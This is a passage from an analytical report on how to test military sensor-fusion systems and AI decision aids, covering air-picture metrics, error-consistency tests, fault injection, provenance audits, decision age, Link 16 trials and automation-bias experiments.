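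Rare errors matter because GenAI.mil is used so widely. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used it and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. Most of those prompts presumably had nothing to do with intelligence, but if one prompt in a million led to a false report, there would be dozens a year.

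One safeguard is to require a source for every claim. If the chatbot invented the nuclear components, the analyst would have found no document to cite. The rule is weaker if the chatbot misread the manifest, because the report could cite a real line that does not support the conclusion. A language model can also produce a plausible but wrong citation, so someone still has to check the document. The rule would work better if reports separated what is in the source from what the analyst or the chatbot inferred.

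Marking AI-written text would have warned commanders that this report needed checking. But the mark would lose its value if most reports carried it, much as warnings about old intelligence did before the Minab strike. The mark should therefore indicate what the AI did, because the label "AI-assisted" would apply both to a report whose central claim came from a chatbot and to one that an analyst wrote and software only formatted.

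A review caught the error late, but it is unclear whether the review was required or one official's initiative. If it was required, it would probably catch other errors too. If an official merely happened to be suspicious, a similar report could get through next time. The Pentagon's statement about rigorous verification suggests that the review was required, but the lack of a common standard suggests that it was not. One source told CNN that AI hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but such accounts include only the errors that somebody noticed.

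Reviewers are independent only if they read the manifest and the intercepts themselves, not just the finished report or a second answer from the same chatbot. A cargo ship moves slowly enough to give them several hours to do so, whereas the crew of the Gettysburg had a minute or two.

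## Measuring whether a fused picture is accurate and states its error correctly

Officials could check the report on the Chinese ship by going back to its sources, but an air picture may hold hundreds of tracks that change every few seconds, so testers have to measure it as a whole. They need to know both how closely the picture matches what is in the air and whether its errors are as small as stated, because a picture can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

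### Eight measures of an air picture

Since the early 2000s, the U.S. armed forces have had standard measures of how well an air picture matches reality. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) defines eight such measures. Analysts calculate most of them after an exercise or simulation by matching each track to a real object.

Suppose 20 aircraft are in an area and a ship holds 24 tracks. Analysts match 21 of the tracks to 18 of the aircraft and cannot match the other three to anything. Of the 18 tracked aircraft, the ship identifies 12 correctly and two wrongly, leaves three unidentified, and shows one twice with conflicting identities.

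| Measure | Definition | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of real objects that have at least one track | 90% |
| Clarity | Tracks per tracked object (ideally 1), and share of tracks that match no object | 1.17 and 12.5% |
| Continuity | How often an object's track number changes, and the longest time it keeps one number | Needs data over time |
| Kinematic accuracy | Root-mean-square error in position and in velocity | Needs true positions and velocities |
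| Identity completeness | Share of tracked objects that have any identity | 83% |
| Identity correctness | Share of tracked objects that have a correct identity and no wrong one | 67% |
| Identity clarity | Share of tracked objects that have both a correct and a wrong identity (ideally 0) | 6% |
| Commonality | Share of tracks that every unit holds with the same number, position and identity | Needs several units |

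The ship's screen would show 24 aircraft when there are 20, and two of the real ones would still be missing. A single accuracy score would not show that the picture has both extra and missing aircraft.

The score also depends on which objects are counted. One Pentagon requirement of the time counted only objects that had an identity, which in this example gives 12 out of 15, or 80%. A ship could meet such a requirement by leaving every difficult track "unknown". The two jets near the Gettysburg were "unknown", so they would have lowered the ship's identity completeness without affecting this ratio.

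Commonality has a different weakness. It compares units with each other, so ships that all show the same wrong identity agree perfectly. The default tolerance for altitude was also wide, at 20,000 feet. The Vincennes reported the airliner at 7,800 feet when it was at 13,500, and two units whose altitudes for the same aircraft differed by that much would have counted as agreeing. The measures would have missed that error anyway, because they use the data in each unit's computer, and the ship's computer had the right altitude.

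The SIAP System Engineering Task Force weights its averages by the number of objects present so that long quiet periods don't dominate the score, but brief errors can still have almost no effect on it. If a ship tracks 40 aircraft for an hour and misidentifies two of them for two minutes, its identity correctness is 99.8%. The ship could fire during those two minutes, so testers should also examine the worst moments individually.

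None of the eight measures uses the picture's stated error. A tracker that is off by 15 m gets the same accuracy score whether its stated error is 15 m or 1 m.

### Duplicate tracks on the F-35

Fusion should produce one track per object, but it can produce several. The Pentagon's operational test office called the F-35's sensor fusion "still unacceptable" in *F-35 JSF*, its report for fiscal year 2016. When all the sensors contributed, a single aircraft's track often split, or several false tracks appeared for one target. Several false ground tracks often appeared when only one enemy emitter was operating. F-35s flying in formation then shared the erroneous tracks over their data link, which multiplied the problem.

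During early development testing, the workaround was to turn off some of the sensors, which means the picture became clearer with less information. The test office considered this workaround unacceptable for combat and contrary to the purpose of fusion.

An understated error can produce such duplicates. A tracker normally assigns a report to an existing track only if it falls within a set limit around the predicted position. For radars A and B from the first example, the gap between reports has a standard deviation of 22 m, so a typical limit of three standard deviations is 67 m. Without bias, the gap exceeds this limit about once in 370 times. If radar B has an unreported bias of 60 m, the gap exceeds it 38% of the time, and each of these reports could start a second track. A wider limit would remove the duplicates, but it would also merge aircraft that fly close together, making the picture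 less complete.

Test conditions also affect the result. Gilmore (2016), the head of the test office, told the Senate that the F-35's detection and fusion performed poorly among dense, realistic radio and radar signals, and worse when several F-35s flew together. A test with one aircraft and a few signals could have missed these problems. Inside Defense reported that in fiscal year 2016 tests, an upgraded E-3 radar aircraft also had difficulty forming one consistent track from several sensors.

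The F-35 has since completed its initial operational testing, in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* report for fiscal year 2025 does not mention duplicate tracks. That is weak evidence of a fix, because the test office also found that the newest software for most of the fleet had not been tested enough to judge its effectiveness. Test crews filed 17 new deficiency reports on this software during the year. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, so fusion software that passes a test in one version may fail it in the next.

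### Comparing actual error with stated error

The normalised error test checks whether a tracker's stated error is right. Testers run the same scenario many times with known true positions and calculate for each run:

normalised error = (estimated position − true position)² / stated variance

The result should average 1 if the stated variance is correct. A higher average means the tracker understates its error, and a lower average means the tracker overstates it.

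For radars A and B with the 60 m bias, the mean squared error is 224 m² and the stated variance is 80 m², so the average should be about 2.8. Chance also moves the average away from 1. Over 50 independent runs, a system that estimates position along one line and states its error correctly would score between about 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of tests, based on the chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, divided by 50. The biased system would almost always score above this range.

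The test is much weaker with fewer runs. With ten, the range for a system that states its error correctly widens to 0.32–2.05, and the biased system would pass more than one time in five. Fifty successive updates of a single track can't replace 50 runs, because the updates share much of the same error.

Averaging the signed errors helps to find the cause. Here the average would be about 12 m, give or take 2 or 3 m after 50 runs, which points to a bias. If radar B were just noisier than stated, the errors would average roughly zero.

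The test also exposes double counting. In the earlier example, two units kept exchanging the same two measurements. After ten messages, the stated variance was 0.7 and the actual variance was 53, so the normalised error would average about 76.

When a tracker estimates several quantities, such as position on two axes, the normalised error is calculated with the full covariance matrix and should average the number of quantities. Covariance intersection often scores too low on this test. In the two-axis example, it stated a variance of 160 on each axis, but the actual variance was 80 when the errors were independent. The normalised error then averages 1 instead of 2, well below the lower limit of about 1.48 for 50 runs. Because the method is deliberately cautious, testers should enforce only the upper limit and treat a low score as a measure of wasted data.

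A good average can hide errors in opposite directions. If a tracker scores 0.4 when aircraft fly straight and 1.6 when they turn, an equal mix of runs averages exactly 1. Testers should calculate the score separately for turns, long ranges, jamming and other conditions that might matter. They also need the accuracy measures, because a radar with a stated error of 1 km and an actual error of 1 km passes this test.

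### Testing without knowing the true position

True positions are available in a simulation, or in an exercise where the aircraft carry satellite navigation recorders. In combat nobody has them for enemy aircraft. The innovation test instead compares each new measurement with the tracker's own prediction. The difference between the two is the innovation, and the test divides its square by the variance it should have:

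normalised innovation = (measurement − prediction)² / (variance of prediction + variance of measurement)

This should also average 1 for a single quantity. In the simplest case, radar A's estimate is the prediction and radar B's is the measurement, so the test divides the squared gap between them by 100 + 400. The table compares the averages the two tests would give for several faults. With 50 runs, the limits for both are again 0.65 and 1.43.

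| Fault | Normalised error (needs true positions) | Normalised gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60 m bias in B | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| B's random error is twice what it states | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Same 60 m bias in A and B | 46 | 1.0 |

The innovation test is the more sensitive of the two when only radar B is biased, because the fused position contains just a fifth of the bias while the gap contains all of it. A 30 m bias is hard to notice in any single pair of reports, but it raises the average to 2.8. The test can't identify which radar is wrong, but comparison with a third independent sensor usually can. If A and C agree and B differs from both, B is probably the biased one.

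The last row shows the most dangerous case. A navigation fault that displaces both radars by 60 m leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the innovation test passes a picture whose actual error is about seven times its stated error. The radars' own data cannot reveal the fault, so somebody has to compare the picture with an outside reference, such as a friendly aircraft that reports its own satellite position or a landmark with known coordinates. A tracker that relies on one radar has the same problem, because its predictions carry the same constant bias as its measurements.

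A result well below 1 also matters, because it can indicate correlated errors. Both scores in the row for that fault are near the limits, so 50 runs might not be enough to detect it. With 200 runs the limits narrow to about 0.81 and 1.21, and both scores would probably fall outside them.

Testers must also apply the innovation test before association. If they use only reports that the tracker accepted, they leave out the 38% of radar B's reports that exceeded the limit and started new tracks. The average for the 60 m bias then drops from 8.2 to 4.7. That still clearly fails the test, but the test could miss a smaller fault because the tracker has excluded the reports that disagree most with its existing tracks.

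### Calibration curves for identity

Testers check identity estimates by comparing stated probabilities with outcomes, because an error in identity, unlike an error in position, can't be measured as a distance. For example, they take all the tracks the system rated about 90% likely to be hostile and calculate the share that were hostile. A calibration curve plots this share for each stated probability. If the system is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal, where the share equals the stated probability.

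The strength of the evidence at each point depends on how many tracks it includes. If 140 of 200 tracks with a stated 90% probability of being hostile turn out to be hostile, the system is clearly overconfident. Seven of ten would be only weak evidence of overconfidence, since a perfectly calibrated system would produce seven or fewer about 7% of the time.

As with position, an overall curve can hide a serious fault. Suppose a system assigns a 90% probability of being hostile to each of 1,000 tracks, and 900 of them are hostile. IFF was working for 900 of the 1,000 tracks, of which 855 were hostile, and had failed for the other 100, of which 45 were hostile. The point sits on the diagonal, yet the system was right only 45% of the time when IFF had failed. A separate curve for each combination of working sources would show this fault.

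A curve from an exercise may not hold in war. In the first identification example, if the system still assumes that 5% of aircraft are hostile when the true share is 1%, it would be right in only 43% of the cases it labels 80%, even if every sensor performed as before. Exercises usually contain a far higher share of hostile aircraft than a normal day of military and civil traffic, so testers have to recalculate the curve for the expected mix of aircraft.

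A system can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 5% of all aircraft are hostile and the system assigns every aircraft a 5% probability of being hostile, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish hostile aircraft from the rest. Testers therefore also need to measure how well the probabilities separate the two groups. Many systems export only a label such as "suspect", and for those the best available check is how often each label is correct.

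### Injecting faults one at a time and together

The tests described so far find faults that happen to occur, while fault injection creates them on purpose. Testers usually replay recorded sensor data with known true positions and change one source. They first run the unaltered data to measure how often the system raises a false alarm, because a monitor that always warns would also catch every fault. They then add each fault at several sizes.

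| Fault | How testers create it | What a sound system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Shift one radar's positions by 10, 30, 60 and 100 m | Flag the disagreement and reduce the radar's weight |
| Delay | Hold back reports by 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds, first with the correct time stamp and then with a false one | Allow for a delay it can see, and flag one it can't |
| Dropout | Remove a source for part of the run | Increase its stated error, and not treat the silence as evidence |
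| Duplication | Send a report twice, first as an exact copy and then through another unit under a new track number | Keep its stated error unchanged |
| Wrong identity | Attach one aircraft's IFF reply to its neighbour | Flag the conflict, and correct the identity when better evidence arrives |

The false time stamp and the disguised copy are the important variants. Software can easily discard a message with the same number as an earlier one. But if the system accepts a copy of radar A's report under a new number, the stated error falls from 8.9 to 6.7 m while the actual error rises to 9.2 m.

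For each fault, testers record the actual and stated errors, whether a warning appeared and, if so, how long it took. They also compare the fused picture with the best single source under the same fault to see whether fusion helped or did harm.

"Best" can mean either the radar a crew would choose beforehand or the one that turns out to be more accurate. Suppose the 60 m bias is in radar A, normally the better one, instead of in B. Radar A's error is then 61 m, radar B's is 20 m and the fused error is 49 m. Fusion beats radar A, which the crew would have chosen, but does far worse than radar B. Testers should report both comparisons. The first shows whether fusion is better than the crew's realistic alternative, and the second shows how much good information fusion failed to use.

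Testing single faults is not enough, because one fault can mask another. A bias in A or B alone fails the innovation test, but the same bias in both passes. Testing every pair takes many runs. Six sources with five kinds of fault each have 30 single faults and 435 pairs, and testing each pair 50 times takes more than 21,000 runs. It makes sense to start with faults that could have a common cause, such as those in two radars that share a navigation reference. On the Gettysburg, such a test would have blocked IFF replies and the jets' Link 16 messages together.

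Most of this work has to be done in simulation, and the simulation itself must be validated. In the F-35's Joint Simulation Environment, pilots fly simulated missions with the aircraft's software, but according to DOT&E, the Pentagon does not expect to approve the simulator's model of the newest software for operational tests until early fiscal year 2027. Flight tests are still needed to check that simulated sensors fail the way real ones do, because the type of failure can affect performance. In the neural-network experiments, a detector that coped with a missing lidar did much worse with a corrupted one.

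### Removing sources and tracing reports

Source ablation measures how much a conclusion depends on each input. Testers remove one source, run the data again from the start and compare the results. They have to start again because if they switched off a source halfway, the existing tracks would still reflect its earlier reports.

If the output barely changes, the source may be redundant, the system may be ignoring it, or the same information may be arriving by another route. The earlier example of three ships that repeated one IFF reading shows how to check for the last of these. The system treated the reports as independent and calculated an 86% probability that the aircraft was hostile. If one report were removed, it would still calculate 56%, which makes the conclusion look fairly robust. If the original reading and everything derived from it were removed, the probability would drop to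 5%. Testers therefore need to remove all the evidence that shares an origin, not just individual messages.

If the output improves without a source, as it did when test crews switched off some of the F-35's sensors, the system is handling that source badly. Removing the source permanently would be a poor remedy, because it may be the only one that works in other conditions. The fault could lie in the source's registration, its stated error or the association rules, and fault injection can help identify which.

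Information can be removed by origin only if the system records where it came from. A provenance audit checks that record. Auditors choose tracks or target records from the display and trace each one back to the original observations. They check who or what made each observation, when it was made, and what later processing changed. They also check whether any of the supporting reports share a source.

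The date on a target record needs particular care, since a recent one may only show when somebody imported the record into a new system or corrected its coordinates. The last observation of how people use the building could still be ten years old. At Minab, the important date was that of the last evidence that the building was military.

Auditors should pick source reports and trace them forwards, as well as tracing backwards from the display, because a backward trace cannot find evidence that never reached the display. A backward audit of the Minab record could have found that the record was old, but only a forward audit would have started with the analyst's 2019 note about the school and found that it had never reached the target database.

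A random sample can show that a record-keeping system generally works, but it gives limited assurance about any one target. If auditors check 100 records and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30 records in a list of 1,000. To lower that upper limit to 1%, they would need to check about 300 records and find no errors. For decisions to strike, it makes more sense to trace every record.

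Auditors also need to know when the fusion system was not working. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight. DOT&E found that the maintenance software cannot log these resets automatically and that pilots have tended to underreport them. An investigator could therefore examine a gap in a track without knowing that the system had restarted. The IFF resets on the Gettysburg similarly left others with incomplete information.

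### How old the evidence is when somebody decides

The eight air-picture measures leave out timeliness because the SIAP System Engineering Task Force reasoned that a picture can't be complete, clear and accurate unless its data are timely. This reasoning works for a fast aircraft, whose old position is soon wrong, but less well for an identity or a building, where old data can look accurate.

According to *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (Gutiérrez, Rampérez and colleagues, 2025), fusion aims at the best possible information about the environment but does not always take account of the decision that follows. The paper also cites earlier findings that the field lacks formal ways to measure information quality. A study can therefore report that fusion improved accuracy without measuring whether the result arrived in time to be useful.

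*Decision Age* (Monzon Baeza, 2026) proposes measuring how old the evidence for a decision is, given the rule for making it. The decision age is the age of the oldest report in the freshest set that satisfies the rule. Suppose the latest reports from three sensors are 1, 3 and 8 seconds old. If any one sensor is enough to raise an alarm, the decision age is 1 second. If two must agree, it is 3 seconds, and if all three must, it is 8 seconds.

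For n independent sensors that each report once every P seconds, with a delay of d seconds, a rule that requires k of them gives an average decision age of:

d + P × k/(n + 1)

The formula works because the ages of n reports, spread at random between d and d + P, divide that interval into n + 1 parts of equal average length, and the k-th youngest report lies at the end of the k-th part. The table applies the formula to sensors that report every 8 seconds with a delay of 1 second.

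| Rule | Average age with three sensors | Average age with six sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 3.0 s | 2.1 s |
| Any two sensors | 5.0 s | 3.3 s |
| All sensors | 7.0 s | 7.9 s |

Monzon Baeza concludes that adding sensors makes automatic decisions older. The table shows that this is true only if the rule also requires the new sensors. If the rule still requires only two, extra sensors make the decision fresher, because it is more likely that two of them have reported recently.

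The effect is larger when sensors report at different rates. In a simulated port with six sources, including a radar, two cameras and a drone, the average decision age rose from 0.75 seconds when any one source was enough to 7.10 seconds when all six had to agree. The tolerance was 6.49 seconds, the time a boat at about 30 knots needs to cover 100 m. Decisions always met this tolerance when the rule required four or fewer sources, but missed it 14% of the time when it required five and 62% when it required six, although the sensors and radio links were unchanged.

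The simulation also gives a reason for caution in source ablation. Under the rule of five, the two cameras together determined the decision age only about 2% of the time, so they looked unimportant. But when the optical camera failed, the rule needed all five remaining sources, including the slowest. The average age rose from 4.2 to 7.1 seconds, and 62% of decisions exceeded the age tolerance. Losing the slower ship-identification broadcasts did less harm, with an average age of 5.2 seconds and 31% of decisions too old.

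These figures come from a model with independent sensors and partly assumed reporting rates, and no one has confirmed them on an operational system. They also measure only the delay that corroboration adds. Commanders require corroboration to prevent false alarms, and a six-second delay may be well worth it if it avoids shooting at a friendly aircraft. Measuring the delay lets a command weigh it against that protection before setting the rule.

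Measuring decision age in the field requires each report to carry the time of the original observation. A time stamp added after processing makes the evidence look fresher than it is, and errors between the sensors' clocks directly distort the result. Monzon Baeza suggests showing operators the decision age divided by the tolerance, so a figure above 1 means the evidence is too old. The same ratio could apply to target records. If a command allowed one year for evidence of a building's use, a ten-year-old record like the one at Minab would have a ratio of 10. However, the ratio would not identify which records were wrong, and neither did the warnings before that strike.

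## Testing whether fusion improves military decisions

A more accurate picture can lead to worse decisions if people check it less. Suppose a crew's display identifies 90% of aircraft correctly (the numbers in this example are invented). The crew checks each identity against other evidence and catches half of the mistakes, so it acts on the right identity 95% of the time. An upgrade then raises the display's accuracy to 94%. The crew now sees so few mistakes that it stops checking, so it acts on the right identity only 94% of the time.

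An improvement can also go unused. Several consoles on the Vincennes showed the airliner's correct altitude, but the captain acted on spoken reports. Or the improvement may be irrelevant to the decision, as when a tracker cuts its position error from 50 m to 10 m but the captain needs to know whose aircraft it is.

Testers have to measure what people do with a fused picture, both when its inputs are sound and when one is wrong. Each of the best available studies covers only part of this. One compared pilots with and without a shared picture but did not vary the picture's accuracy. The others gave people wrong advice but did not show them a fused picture.

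### Air combat with and without Link 16

In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the U.S. Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16. RAND analysed the results in its *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005). The comparison covered more than 12,000 training sorties, by day and night, and the engagements ranged from two "Blue" fighters against two "Red" ones to eight against 16. A radar aircraft directed the Blue fighters in every case. The Red side had only voice radio, and its capability stayed the same throughout.

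| Conditions | Red aircraft shot down per Blue aircraft, voice only | The same, with Link 16 | Blue losses per 100 Red losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 32 → 12 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 28 → 11 |

Link 16 improved the exchange ratio about 2.6 times in both conditions. With so many sorties, chance is an unlikely explanation.

RAND plausibly explains how the link helped. Over voice radio, the controllers could pass on about three tracks every ten seconds, and only one person could speak on a channel at a time. Each pilot had to work out the reported aircraft's position from the words, estimate where it had gone since, and keep listening for the next report. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each able to carry one track, and shows the tracks on a screen. Pilots told RAND that this left them more time to decide what to do.

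RAND modelled the opening of a fight between four aircraft on each side to estimate how much more pilots knew with Link 16 than with voice radio. It gave a pilot full credit for position data less than a second old, a quarter of the credit for data one to ten seconds old, and none for older data. Pilots' average score across detection, identity, position and velocity was 0.40 with voice radio and 0.91 with Link 16, although their sensors were the same.

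Whether better information leads to better decisions is less certain. RAND had no data on the decisions pilots made. It formally interviewed two pilots who had flown with Link 16 and discussed the findings with four others. Its scores for decision quality, 0.2 and 1.0, measure only whether pilots would have known enough to use four improved tactics.

Those tactics also complicate the comparison. A wingman who mostly guarded the leader when using voice radio could join the attack with Link 16, which roughly doubled the group's firepower, and other fighters could lie in wait with their radars off. The higher exchange ratio therefore reflects both the information and the new tactics, and RAND lacked the data to separate their effects. An air force that installed the link but kept its old tactics might gain much less.

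The trials are also better evidence for sharing tracks quickly than for merging them by computer. According to RAND, Link 16 automatically fused the positions of Blue aircraft but not Red aircraft. If a fighter and the radar aircraft reported the same enemy, the pilot still had to combine the reports mentally, though the screen made this much easier.

Above all, the trials compared communications equipment, so they don't show what happens when the shared picture is wrong. RAND acknowledged that its measure of information sharing should consider whether the information was correct, not only how much was shared. Wingmen had flown defensively in case an enemy approached from an unknown position, but in their new role they joined the attack. They would no longer provide that protection if the shared picture lacked a track, so the tactic that helps most when the picture is complete could make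 a missing track more dangerous.

An exchange ratio is also a poor guide to cases like the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, because it leaves out shots at airliners and does not separate Blue aircraft lost to the enemy from those lost to friendly fire.

More recent evidence for fusion concerns speed and staffing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a finding that 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, a U.S. Army headquarters, used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison, as the paper gives it, does not include the rate of wrong targets.

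### How people respond to an identification aid

Experiments with identification aids include cases in which the aid gives a wrong answer. They test for automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it.

In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and practised on five images. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten more images, with some features hidden. After most answers, an AI or a human analyst offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

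They did so 23% of the time. The probability of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% at a middling level, and 16% at the highest. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. But these figures count switches to right and wrong advice alike, so they measure how much people relied on the aid, not how good their decisions were.

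Kahn and colleagues separated the two kinds of switch when they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. The results below are for the easier images, where participants could see enough to check the advice.

| Result | West Point cadets | Comparison group |
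|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Reported as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the comparison group to follow wrong advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, so the cadets' greater skill at the task does not appear to be the only reason for it. The adjustment was important because the comparison group scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has little reason to refuse advice.

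Military education is a suggested explanation for the difference between the cadets and the comparison group, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the comparison group, and AI tools had become far more familiar in between.

The last row of the table needs more caution. With 236 cadets, five easy images each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice. The reported total is 516, so it appears to include trials in which the AI merely confirmed the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice, and the 44% would not mean that cadets refused nearly half of the useful corrections.

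Kahn and colleagues also present the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of the airliner. The official investigation does not support this account. The crew disregarded correct data, but the ship's computer never identified the aircraft as an airliner.

The finding most relevant to fused pictures is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the aid had been extensively tested as when they heard that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested aid would be sensible in service if the description were true. In the experiment, though, the advice was right or wrong at random whatever the description, so trusting the "tested" aid brought no advantage.

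Stated confidence can have a similar effect. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) used a target detection task and varied how expert an imperfect aid appeared and how much confidence it expressed. The 41 participants were more willing to comply with an expert aid that expressed high confidence. A fused picture with a silent fault resembles a well-tested, confident aid that happens to be wrong, because its reputation and stated error do not change when the fault begins.

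These experiments probably understate the problem in two ways. Participants looked at the image and committed to an answer before they received advice, whereas a fused display often presents the conclusion first. The advice was also often wrong, while users of a military system that is right 98% of the time get little practice in doubting it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

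The experiments also tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Some staff who handled the Minab target reportedly made this kind of error when they expected Maven to flag old intelligence. The West Point test could not measure errors of omission because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer.

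### A trial that crosses the display with a fault

The missing experiment would vary both the display and the quality of the inputs, giving four conditions. Crews would use either a fused display or separate displays of the same sources, and the inputs would either be sound or contain one silent fault, such as a biased radar or an IFF reply attached to the wrong aircraft. Both displays should use the same recorded scenario, so that neither group gets an easier problem.

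Both groups need equal practice with their displays. A crew that has used only fused pictures for years would do badly with separate sensor displays at first, and testers could credit fusion for a difference caused by practice.

The scenarios must include aircraft that the crew should not shoot, because a test that counted only enemies hit would give the best score to a crew that fired at everything. In an infantry experiment by Defence R&D Canada (2009), participants moved through a simulated environment and tried to shoot only enemies, whom they could distinguish by uniform, equipment and the response of an identification system.

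| Measure | What testers record |
|---|---|
| Correct engagements | Share of hostile aircraft that the crew engages in time |
| Wrong engagements | Friendly and neutral aircraft that the crew engages, counted separately |
| Time | Seconds from first detection to a decision, including decisions not to fire |
| Stated confidence | The crew's probability that its identification is right, given before it learns the outcome |
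| Fault noticed | Whether the crew says that a source is wrong, which one it names and how soon |

The last measure can bias the others, because crews who are asked during a run whether any source looks wrong will start looking for faults. It is better to record what they say unprompted and ask directly only after the final decision.

Faults must also be rare, since a crew that meets one in every second run will expect it. Testing rare faults takes many runs, which regular pilot training could provide, as it did for the Air Force's Link 16 comparison. If one in 20 of those 12,000 sorties had contained a deliberate fault, the Air Force would have had 600 sorties with faults to study. Most of this testing would have to use simulators or simulated weapons, and safety staff would need to know the true picture throughout.

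Testers should also vary how reliable the system is when nothing has been tampered with. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* describes a laboratory study that examined both overreliance and underuse, using aids that were correct about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. A crew that is right to follow the 90% aid may be wrong to follow the 60% one, so a test at a single reliability level cannot show whether people adjust how much they rely on the system.

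### How common faults must be before fusion does harm

Suppose such a trial produced the following shares of correct decisions. The numbers are invented.

| Display | Sound inputs | One silent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 80% | 70% |
| Fused | 90% | 50% |

A trial with only sound inputs would have found that fusion adds ten points, and a trial with only faulty inputs that it costs 20. Which effect matters more depends on how often faults occur. If p is the share of decisions that crews make with a fault present, the gain and the loss are equal when:

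(1 − p) × 10 = p × 20

This gives p = 1/3. If all errors are equally serious, fusion helps when fewer than one in three decisions involves a fault. With a fault in 10% of decisions, crews with the fused display would be right 86% of the time and those with separate displays 79%. With a fault in half of decisions, the figures would be 70% and 75%.

However, errors are rarely equally serious. If the mistakes crews make with sound inputs are mostly delays, and those under a fault are mostly shots at friendly aircraft, each mistake under a fault might count five times as much. The 20-point loss then counts as 100 points, and the break-even rate falls to 10/110, or about 9%.

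The relevant fault rate is the share of decisions affected rather than the share of operating hours, because a fault present for 1% of the year could affect far more than 1% of decisions to fire if it tends to occur in combat. Enemies deliberately jam sensors during combat, and heavy use, unfamiliar units and hurried watch changes can also make faults more likely then.

A small trial would not estimate the break-even rate precisely. With 100 independent decisions in each of the four conditions, the 95% interval for the rate in this example runs from about 7% to 60%. With 400 in each, it narrows to between 20% and 46%. Decisions by the same crew resemble each other, so a real trial would need more decisions to reach the same precision.

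The break-even rate also depends on whether the crew can detect faults. If a monitor caught half of the faults and the crew then switched successfully to the separate displays, the average loss under a fault would drop from 20 points to 10, and the break-even rate would rise from one in three to one in two. If false alarms also sent the crew to the separate displays in one out of ten cases without a fault, the break-even rate would be 47%.

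Stated confidence provides information that the share of correct decisions does not. Imagine that crews with separate displays say they are 80% sure when the inputs are sound and 70% sure under a fault. These crews recognize that they know less under a fault. If crews with the fused display say 90% in both cases, their confidence under a fault is 40 points higher than their share of correct decisions. A commander who might ask for another check on hearing "70%" has no reason to do so on hearing "90%".

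### Showing source, age, disagreement and missing inputs

Fusion systems could show more of the evidence behind a track, so that crews have a better chance of noticing a fault. Based on the cases, the most useful things to add are which sources support an identity, how old the evidence is, whether the sources disagree, and which expected inputs are missing.

A single probability cannot show why an identification is uncertain. Two aircraft may each have a 50% probability of being hostile, one because no sensor has identified it and the other because two sensors contradict each other. The first aircraft needs another look, while the conflict over the second probably comes from a faulty sensor.

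*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification (2022)* distinguishes four problems that a system for identifying aircraft and ships must handle. The evidence may be imprecise, it may belong to a different object, the sources may conflict, or the true identity may be missing from the list of possibilities. The paper argues that automated systems should convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the user.

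The transferable belief model is a method that keeps some of these apart. It lets a source leave part of its belief undecided. For example, one source might assign 0.6 to "hostile" and leave 0.4 undecided, while another assigns 0.5 to "friendly" and leaves 0.5 undecided. Multiplying every pair gives:

- hostile: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- friendly: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
- undecided: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
- contradiction: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

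A method that drops the contradiction and rescales the other three figures would report 43% for "hostile" without showing the operator that the sources disagreed.

Missing inputs are harder to show, because what their absence means depends on the source. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) describes two aids for soldiers, IFF and blue-force tracking, which supplies the positions of friendly units. A soldier who sees no friendly symbol at a location may conclude that no friendly unit is there, although one may have moved there since its last report. A good tracking display would therefore also list units that have stopped reporting, much as an IFF display should show whether the receiver is working.

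Extra indicators take time to read. If 24 tracks each carry four, reading all 96 at half a second each takes 48 seconds. The Gettysburg's crew had only a minute or two between detection and launch. The pilots with voice radio in the Link 16 trials had a similar problem, since assembling separate reports took much of their attention.

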